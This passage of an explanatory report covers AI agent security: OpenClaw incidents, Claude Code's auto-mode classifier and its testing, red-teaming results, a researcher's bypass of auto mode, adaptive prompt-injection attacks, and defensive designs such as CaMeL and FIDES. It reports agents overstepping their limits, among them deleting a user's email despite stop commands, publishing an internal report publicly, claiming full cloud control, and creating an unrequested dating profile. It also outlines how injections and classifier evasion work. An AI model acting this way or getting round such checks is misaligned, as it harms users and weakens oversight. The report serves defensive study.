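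Yue's instruction to confirm was only text, which the model could fail to follow. OpenClaw's documentation describes written instructions as "soft guidance" and permissions, approval rules and sandboxes as firm limits. Read-only mailbox access, or a gateway rule that held every deletion until she pressed a button, would have saved her messages.

Her attempts to stop it failed for a similar reason. She sent the stop commands as chat messages to the misbehaving agent. An emergency stop has to act on the program that runs the model, so that it works whatever the model does next.

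Yue's experience is a single case and does not show how often such accidents happen, but it does suggest that expertise is a poor substitute for limits in the software. In another case from February, Jack Luo, a student, found that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches. He had asked it to explore sites for agents, but not to find him a date.

### Restrictions and repairs

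By 19 February, Meta and other AI companies had restricted OpenClaw over security fears, according to a headline in Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). In March, Chinese authorities restricted its use at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of leaks and unauthorised deletion.

Neither the companies nor China rejected such agents altogether. China's national internet emergency centre helped publish a guide to using OpenClaw safely, and Baidu and Tencent launched business versions with extra security controls, according to headlines collected in DoNews' *openclaw*. Several Chinese local governments offered support to firms building on it. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May the company was internally testing a product based on it.

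Meanwhile, the developers added many protections. On an ordinary computer, the gateway now accepts connections only from that machine unless the owner changes the setting, which addresses the open control panels. A built-in audit checks for risky settings. Version 2.0 strengthened sandboxing, improved password handling and added separate permissions for different users. Franzen judged that OpenClaw could now address many of the concerns that had inspired more isolated rivals such as NanoClaw, "but not necessarily by default".

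Default settings matter a great deal because protections that only specialists switch on will not help other users. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, says he would not be comfortable running such an agent without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules. He thinks many people just install it on their laptops.

The security firm Trail of Bits also examined the code and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) says the developers have fixed all the flaws that needed action. Some flaws arose because a permission did not carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next, or because an agent kept working after its access had ended. These fixes are useful because they repair controls that should contain a hijacked model.

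The audit is weaker evidence about prompt injection. OpenClaw's policy is to close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a login, a sandbox or some other firm control. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, because no patch to OpenClaw can make a language model immune to prompt injection. But under this policy, if an injected prompt made an agent send its owner's letters to an attacker, using only permissions the owner had granted, OpenClaw would not count it as a vulnerability.

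### Whether anyone should use it

McKerchar recommends treating OpenClaw as a research project and running it only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. He thinks even organisations with deep expertise would struggle to make it safe while keeping it productive. Following this advice would prevent most of the harm described above, but it would also rule out managing a real inbox or calendar, which is the main reason many people want a personal agent.

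The OpenClaw Foundation is betting that companies can give agents broad access and still protect sensitive data. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announces an edition that separates trusted from untrusted work and combines sandboxes, detailed permissions and reviews by other models. Red Hat and OpenAI are piloting it, and OpenAI already gives OpenClaw agents full access to codebases. One OpenAI engineer describes an agent that finds the cause of a fault, writes the fix and merges it into the product.

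That is a real use with sensitive material, but in a favourable setting. OpenAI started the enterprise project and employs people who can configure it well. Engineers can also use the history of a company's code to reverse a bad change, whereas nobody can recall a leaked medical letter. Lin describes the software as suitable for internal pilots, and the announcement includes no measured rate of attacks or accidents.

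The two sides agree more than they first appear to. McKerchar expects agents to enter important work before anyone has robust ways to secure them, and says security teams will have to manage the risk as they do with other imperfect systems. OpenClaw's documentation says no setup is "perfectly secure" and advises owners to start with the least access that works. They disagree mainly about whether an agent restricted enough to be safe would still be worth having. That probably depends on the task. An agent that proposes calendar entries doesn't need access to a password manager, but one that handles all of a person's affairs needs much of their private data.

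Many users accept the risk because the benefits are immediate. One developer's agent negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a car by email while he slept, according to All Things Open. Snyk collected accounts of people building websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep. These users can judge the time they save much better than the chance of a theft. They also risk other people's secrets, since a mailbox contains emails from friends, patients or clients who never agreed to let an agent read them.

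### What the uptake shows

OpenClaw's growth is good evidence that people want agents that work across many applications. McKerchar argues that a small, experimental project that can be expensive to run would not have spread so fast without that demand. The growth also supports Branwen's prediction that users would prefer AI that acts.

The size of the demand is harder to establish. GitHub stars measure interest rather than use, and one person can register many agents on Moltbook. Lin wrote in September that deployment of agents like OpenClaw "remains limited" and that most organisations' IT departments ban them by default. The claim may be somewhat convenient, since Lin was announcing a product meant to solve that problem, but Lin was also conceding that the original OpenClaw had not won companies over.

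OpenClaw's uptake also does not show that people need one agent with access to everything, because its users were not choosing between it and an equally polished set of narrow tools. OpenClaw was free, open to modification and outside the control of a large AI company, which appealed to developers who distrusted commercial assistants. Several narrow tools might handle some of its popular uses, such as checking in for flights or organising a calendar, equally well.

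Popularity is even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent for a month and none suffers a theft. By the earlier formula, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result if each person's monthly risk were 0.3%. That adds up to about 3.5% over a year, which is far too high for a bank account. The calculation also assumes that victims notice the theft. O'Reilly warns that data stolen through an agent's normal connections can look like ordinary traffic, so some satisfied users may have lost data without knowing.

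## Claude Code's auto mode and trust based on test results

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on its owner's computer without asking. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, but users clicked "approve" so often that many stopped paying attention. In August 2026 Anthropic gave most of these decisions to a classifier, in a setting called auto mode, and made that setting the default for many users. Coding agents can often reach passwords, customer databases and unpublished code, so a wrong decision can expose sensitive data.

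Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence that the classifier does the job at least as well as a typical user. Auto mode became the default on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. On 22 October Anthropic said most Claude apps would get the same default the following week, although the article's data came only from Claude Code.

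Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users also complete about 25% more code changes, though people who choose the setting may already have been busier.

### How auto mode works

An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the sequence:

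1. Claude proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command.
2. Ordinary software compares the action with a list of permission rules. The rules always let Claude read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where the user can review and undo a bad change.
3. Any other action goes to the classifier. This includes most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
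4. If the classifier approves, the action runs. If the classifier blocks it, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running with no user present, it stops.

Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let Claude run arbitrary programs, because the commands it allowed would bypass the classifier.

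The classifier is a second language model that works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no check, tuned to block when in doubt, and then reasons at length only about the actions that check blocks. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check would have stopped.

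Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. It withholds Claude's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the files and web pages Claude has read. Suppose a planted instruction in a file tells Claude to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and Claude obeys. The classifier receives only the user's request for help with a bug and Claude's attempt to send passwords to a stranger, which plainly don't match. The drawback is that the classifier can't always check where a detail came from. If Claude proposes to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier may not be able to tell whether Claude looked the job up or guessed.

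A separate detector scans files, web pages and the output of other programs before Claude reads them, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of Claude. Claude still reads the flagged text. A prompt injection succeeds only if it misleads Claude despite any warning and the classifier then accepts the resulting action.

The permission rules and the limit on repeated blocks are deterministic controls. Ordinary software enforces them, and no text the model reads can change them. Between those two controls, a classifier, which is itself a model, judges whether to approve an action. Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but it must still recognise them.

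The engineers tuned auto mode mainly to catch honest mistakes and excessive initiative. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode blocked both actions.

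### How well people check

Anthropic's argument depends as much on human approval being a weak safeguard as on the classifier being a strong one. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a kind of command.

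To measure how well people check permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The command existed only in the displayed text, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

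Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and a developer working on her employer's customer database would probably look more carefully. But she would need to be more than six times as vigilant as the average tester to match auto mode. Although Anthropic paid for the study and had an interest in the result, the gap is too large for small design flaws to explain.

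People seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, not because of safety concerns. Still, the difference suggests that human approval works better when requests are rare and concern something the person can judge.

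Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment gives little support for that advice, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even when they were fresh. A person who reviews only a few actions, and knows they are important, may well do much better, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

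### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. A 7 on the ten-point severity scale meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

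This comparison covers real work but is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own setting, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as the others, auto mode would have had more of these harmful sessions per thousand overall. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates, so readers cannot rule this out.

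### How often the classifier fails

For the earlier engineering post, Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions without proper authorisation. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one example, a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history. The engineers had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

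The classifier missed a smaller share of artificial attempts to send out private data, 5.7% of 1,000, probably because a secret being sent to an unknown server is easier to recognise than a misread request.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the attacks, which included inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommended changes. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether the destination of some code was public or private. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode stopped about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

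The gain on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic had done more than memorise Apollo's examples. But the same team devised both sets, so an attacker with different ideas might find other gaps. The percentages come from Anthropic's post. Apollo's own account gives no miss rates and does not state who paid for the pilot. Apollo also sells a monitoring product for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

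Apollo also points out that a classifier needs enough information to judge whether an action is safe, but that more information makes it slower and more expensive and gives attackers more places to plant text.

### No successes in 720 attempts

A classifier that misses one dangerous action in ten can still be part of a system that stops nearly every prompt injection, because most planted instructions fail to mislead the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the whole system. The testers ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. In each scenario, a successful attack would have stolen data, committed fraud or done something similarly hard to reverse. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode.

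The testers also attacked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running the GPT-5.6 Sol model. With Auto-review, a feature similar to auto mode, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% succeeded. Anthropic published these figures shortly after OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, so they may already have been out of date. The testers connected both agents to the web through their own software and did not test the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

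The attacks had an important weakness because the testers had tuned them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the newer models or auto mode. A real attacker can subscribe to Claude Code and practise on the current version.

The test also shows little about what auto mode adds. With auto mode off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. Even if auto mode had no effect, another run would have had about a one in seven chance of producing no successes.

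Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 contains better evidence that auto mode helps. One test used prompt injections from professional attackers against models using a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, roughly 406 of the 1,290 attempts (31.5%) succeeded against Opus 4.8. With auto mode, one did. Scenarios with at least one success fell from 71 to none for Mythos 5 and from 11 to none for Opus 5. Anthropic ran the test itself, and used Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, rather than Claude Code.

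Even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate per attempt, *p*, at which *n* independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. From the earlier formula for repeated attempts:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If all 720 attempts were independent, the bound would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because a model that resists a planted instruction once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4%, and it applies to the share of scenarios in which an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once.

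Anthropic's own results show why the number of scenarios matters. In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 controlled a computer through its screen. Only 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, but all of the roughly 15 successes came in a single scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. A test that left out that scenario could have missed the problem, even with thousands of attempts.

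The true rate may be far below 4%, which is only the highest rate the test could not rule out. To lower that bound to 0.1%, testers would need to run about 3,000 independent scenarios without a single successful attack. That would be expensive, and a 0.1% failure rate could still be too high for an agent that reads text from strangers all day.

### Why fixed tests mislead

These bounds hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Attackers look for methods the test left out, so a new kind of attack could succeed far more often than either 0.4% or 4% of the time.

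Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Anthropic's system card cites in its warning about fixed tests. They examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must defeat. Their programs repeatedly tried an attack, measured how close it came to working and revised it. Human attackers also took part. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the twelve defences.

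The defences were the same in both sets of tests. The earlier figures were low because the developers had mostly used attacks designed for other targets, just as Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned on Opus 4.7. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, also contributed to Anthropic's post about auto mode, so the company knew about this limitation.

Jailbreaks of newer models show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get three Claude models to help with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed tricks for disguising a request hardly ever worked any more, and most of the successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, but the result suggests that a test made of old tricks gets easier for each new generation of models to pass,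 even if a determined attacker's chances stay the same or improve.

A good result in one setting also may not carry over to another. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

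The perfect coding score did not last either. By July, Anthropic was using a stronger automated attacker for its coding tests, which breached the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be so much weaker than its predecessor, so the change probably reflects a harder test. Anthropic has also retired an older set of attacks because its models had scored close to the maximum for several releases.

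### How current models compare

The most detailed recent comparison of companies uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Its 1,130 attacks cover 28 scenarios and had worked well against different models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, as Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 5.

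| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, making it more likely to work than fifteen attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic ran the comparison, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' services may have included some. If so, the comparison put Claude at a disadvantage. The attacks were a fixed set, so the table measures how well each model resists known attacks, not how long it would withstand an attacker targeting that model specifically.

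Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. In late 2025, attack success rates reached 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on an earlier Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but also said the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some cases. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. That should help people who run agents all day and cannot afford the strongest models.

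According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed OpenAI's tests when testers typed an attack into the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. An agent that reads email or web pages mostly faces the second kind of attack.

Google has disclosed less. It called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and reported improvements over earlier models, but VentureBeat found no absolute attack success rates for different uses and no figures for repeated attempts. The table leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro because people had used it to develop the attacks, which would have made its score unfairly bad. Google also describes having specialists attack the version of Gemini in its office software to find new weaknesses, but that description doesn't include measured results.

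Meta publishes figures for a separate set of defences that developers can add to a model. In a later comparison of the companies, VentureBeat reported that two of these defences together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public test with 97 tasks. This is a tenfold reduction, but the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also looked strong on this kind of fixed, public test.

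When Anthropic released a browser extension running Opus 4.5, it reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk.

### Rehberger's attack and Anthropic's reply

Some people at Anthropic were very confident in auto mode. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the August announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier was better than asking people to approve every few steps, but noted that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and doubted that any version of auto mode could protect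 against malicious software that looked like a normal part of a project.

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that he had got code to run on the user's machine in 60 to 80% of a small number of trials with Opus 5 in auto mode.

The small sample makes the exact percentage uncertain, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general failure rate of 0.4% or even 4%. It does not contradict the Trajectory Labs test, because Rehberger designed a new attack for this target. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later accepted a reader's point that the attack was not prompt injection in the classic sense, since the model never followed a planted instruction. A test made up entirely of prompt injections could not have measured this risk. In a few runs, Claude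 detected that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but the classifier blocked the command.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Companies use that label for reports they find useful but don't think describe a flaw that needs fixing. Anthropic's position was that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. For real protection, the company recommended isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network connections.

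This reply is consistent with the August announcement, which warned that auto mode does not eliminate risk. But the warning came near the end of a long article whose headline results included a success rate of zero, and many users won't read that far. An ordinary user who sees the safer-sounding option become the default could reasonably assume it is safe enough for sensitive work.

Other outside tests have found weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that researchers got malicious code to run through both Claude Code and Codex in their automatic modes, using somewhat older models. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* says that Apollo found vulnerabilities in Codex's Auto-review during a September pilot and is helping OpenAI fix them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System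 Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, though this warning is about its alignment tests, which concern a model's own behaviour and not prompt injection.

Auto mode is very likely an improvement for someone who had been approving everything or had switched the checks off. It is a much weaker reason to give an agent more access. A developer who relies on the classifier and starts leaving Claude Code alone for hours with access to a customer database may face more risk than when she was clicking "approve". Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, and keeping passwords and personal files out of their reach. Willison agrees. Earlier in August he had written that the best models were astonishingly good at getting through firewalls when they trusted the source of their instructions,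 which made him want to "double down" on ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

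## CaMeL and agents built so that outside text cannot give orders

An attacker who misleads both the agent and auto mode's classifier can still steal data. Some researchers assume that attackers will always find a way to mislead a language model, so they design the software around the model so that it can do little harm when misled. The best-known result is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind described in 2025. It builds on a proposal Simon Willison made in 2023.

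### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The "privileged" model takes the user's requests and can use tools, for example to send email, but never reads outside text. The "quarantined" model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

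When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, store it under a name such as VAR1, and then get VAR1 summarised. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model handles only the names. If the email contains an order to delete every message, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything.

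As the one exception, Willison allowed the quarantined model to give the privileged model an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", because such an answer cannot contain an instruction.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single feature that mistakenly passed outside text to the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker who hijacked the quarantined model could also make it write a summary persuading the user to paste private data into a website.

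The DeepMind researchers found a further weakness. The privileged model decides what to do, but it often needs details from outside text. If it uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's email address, an attacker's text could make the quarantined model return a different one. The privileged model would then send a confidential document to the attacker without having read the attacker's text.

### One request, step by step

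CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design using a request much like the one below.

A user tells the assistant: "Send the sales report to the address in Bob's latest email." Bob's email quotes a message from a stranger, who has planted an order to forward the user's password-reset emails and a false address for Bob. The privileged model receives only the user's request, and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python:

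```
email   = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("Which address does Bob give?", email)
report  = open_file("sales report")
send(report, to=address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches Bob's email and labels it untrusted, because outsiders can influence what it contains.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which must reply with an email address. The interpreter labels this address untrusted too, because it came from the email.
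3. It opens the report and records who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, it checks the policy for outgoing email. The policy might allow addresses the company already knows and require the user's approval for any other.

The order to forward the password-reset emails fails because the program has no line that forwards them, and the quarantined model cannot add one. Rewording the order to make it more persuasive therefore doesn't help the attacker.

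But the quarantined model may well return the false address, leaving only the policy check in step 4 to stop the report from being sent there. If the address is unknown, the interpreter prompts the user, who may not remember Bob's real address and may approve the false one. If the policy allows any address inside the company, the attacker could still redirect the report to the wrong colleague.

CaMeL also does not protect against text that only misleads its reader, such as a false summary of a poisoned document. Its designers excluded this harm from their goals, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

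The division of labour can improve privacy in another way. Planning needs a strong model, which usually runs on its developer's servers, but a smaller model on the user's computer may be able to find an address in an email. The strong model's developer would then receive the user's request but none of their mail. This applies Drexler's rule that a component cannot reveal information it does not have.

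### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's record-keeping is a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. Software labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that would send the data somewhere its label forbids. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for using this technique in agents and describes FIDES, a system the team built at Microsoft.

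Each piece of data has two labels. The trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the secrecy label lists the people who may read the data. When a model produces *z* from *x* and *y*, the software combines their labels as follows:

- *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), the people who may read both.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are allowed to read a trusted budget, and Ben, Chloe and Dev are allowed to read an untrusted email. A summary of both is untrusted, and only Ben and Chloe are allowed to read it. The rule is cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used, so a summary of ten documents gets the strictest combination of their labels even if the model used only one of them.

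Before each action, the software can enforce two policies. The trusted-action policy allows an action with real consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it or its important details. The permitted-flow policy allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The permitted-flow policy alone would not stop planted text from triggering a message, but it would keep secrets from reaching anyone not permitted to read them. If the software enforced only the trusted-action policy, secrets could still go to outsiders, but only when no outside text had influenced the decision, so the user presumably wanted them sent.

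FIDES gives the agent more freedom than CaMeL. CaMeL writes its program before it reads any outside text, whereas the planning model in FIDES works one step at a time and can react to results. FIDES normally hides untrusted results from the planner, as in Willison's design. The planner can open one, but from then on the software treats its decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

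The difference matters for a request such as "do the tasks due today in my to-do app". Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of actions would complete it whatever the files and emails contained. Forwarding the three latest emails to a manager is data-independent, but working through a to-do list isn't, because the agent has to read the list to find out what to do. FIDES can read the list but may then be unable to carry out the tasks on it.

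As a compromise, the planner can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question. The answer carries only one bit of information, and a policy may let the agent act on it. An attacker can still change the answer from no to yes, which may be harmless when the question is whether an email mentions lunch, but not when it is whether a manager has approved a payment.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

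*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build such agents. The first five follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. The sixth deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent can no longer do | What an attacker can still influence |
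|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | React to results | The choice among listed actions, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the plan | The details of planned actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Read the documents side by side | The answer about the attacker's own document |
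| Dual model | The planner handles names that stand for outside text | Read the text it is acting on | The values behind the names, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Add steps it did not foresee | Values that the policies fail to check |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt once the model has acted on it | Consult the prompt when writing its answer | The action chosen before the deletion |

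The map-reduce pattern can limit what an attacker gains. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could write a malicious file that gets sent to the accounts department, but could have achieved the same thing by writing an invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as those agents rely on current language models. They ask instead which useful agents people can build today, and apply these patterns to ten examples, including a booking assistant and a chatbot for medical diagnosis.

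### What the protection costs

Most developers of these systems measure them on AgentDojo, a simulated office with 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and email, and 629 test cases with text planted by an attacker. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in DeepMind's own test, and no attack of the kind it was meant to stop succeeded. The same model without CaMeL completed 84%. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

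Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the o1 reasoning model. With the policies switched off, its added components reduced task completion by 6.3% and attacks succeeded again. The policies block the attacks, and hiding untrusted text lets the agent complete more tasks without violating them.

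CaMeL provides strong protection but lowers task completion by seven percentage points. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss from such defences at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they argue that the usual comparison is unfair. Researchers have counted only the tasks a protected agent completes without asking anyone, and compared them with those of an unprotected agent that can act freely. Real agents often ask for permission before consequential actions, and information-flow control can show that many of those requests are unnecessary.

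They compared four agents running o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The basic agent asked for approval before every consequential action, and the others asked only when an action would break a policy. Prudentia, the group's own system, builds on FIDES and gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that it can account for them in its plans.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
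|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 24.3% | 48 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, the protected agents are more autonomous than the basic one. That is a good argument for information-flow control where the alternative is constant approval. The argument is weaker where the alternative is auto mode, which also rarely requires approval but offers no guarantee.

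Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of an action. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves time, but a mistake can do more harm. If an attacker has added an eleventh job, a user who skims the email and vouches for it also tells the software to trust that job. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch harmful requests, but most testers in Anthropic's study failed to do so.

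### False facts instead of false orders

An attacker can corrupt the information an agent uses without changing the agent's goal, as with the false address in Bob's email. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) made agents mistake an attacker's text for reliable facts, such as who had sent a message.

The attacks worked on widely used products. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command because it appeared to come from the person in charge of a software project. All three asked the user for approval first, but their explanations repeated the false claim, so the request looked reasonable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

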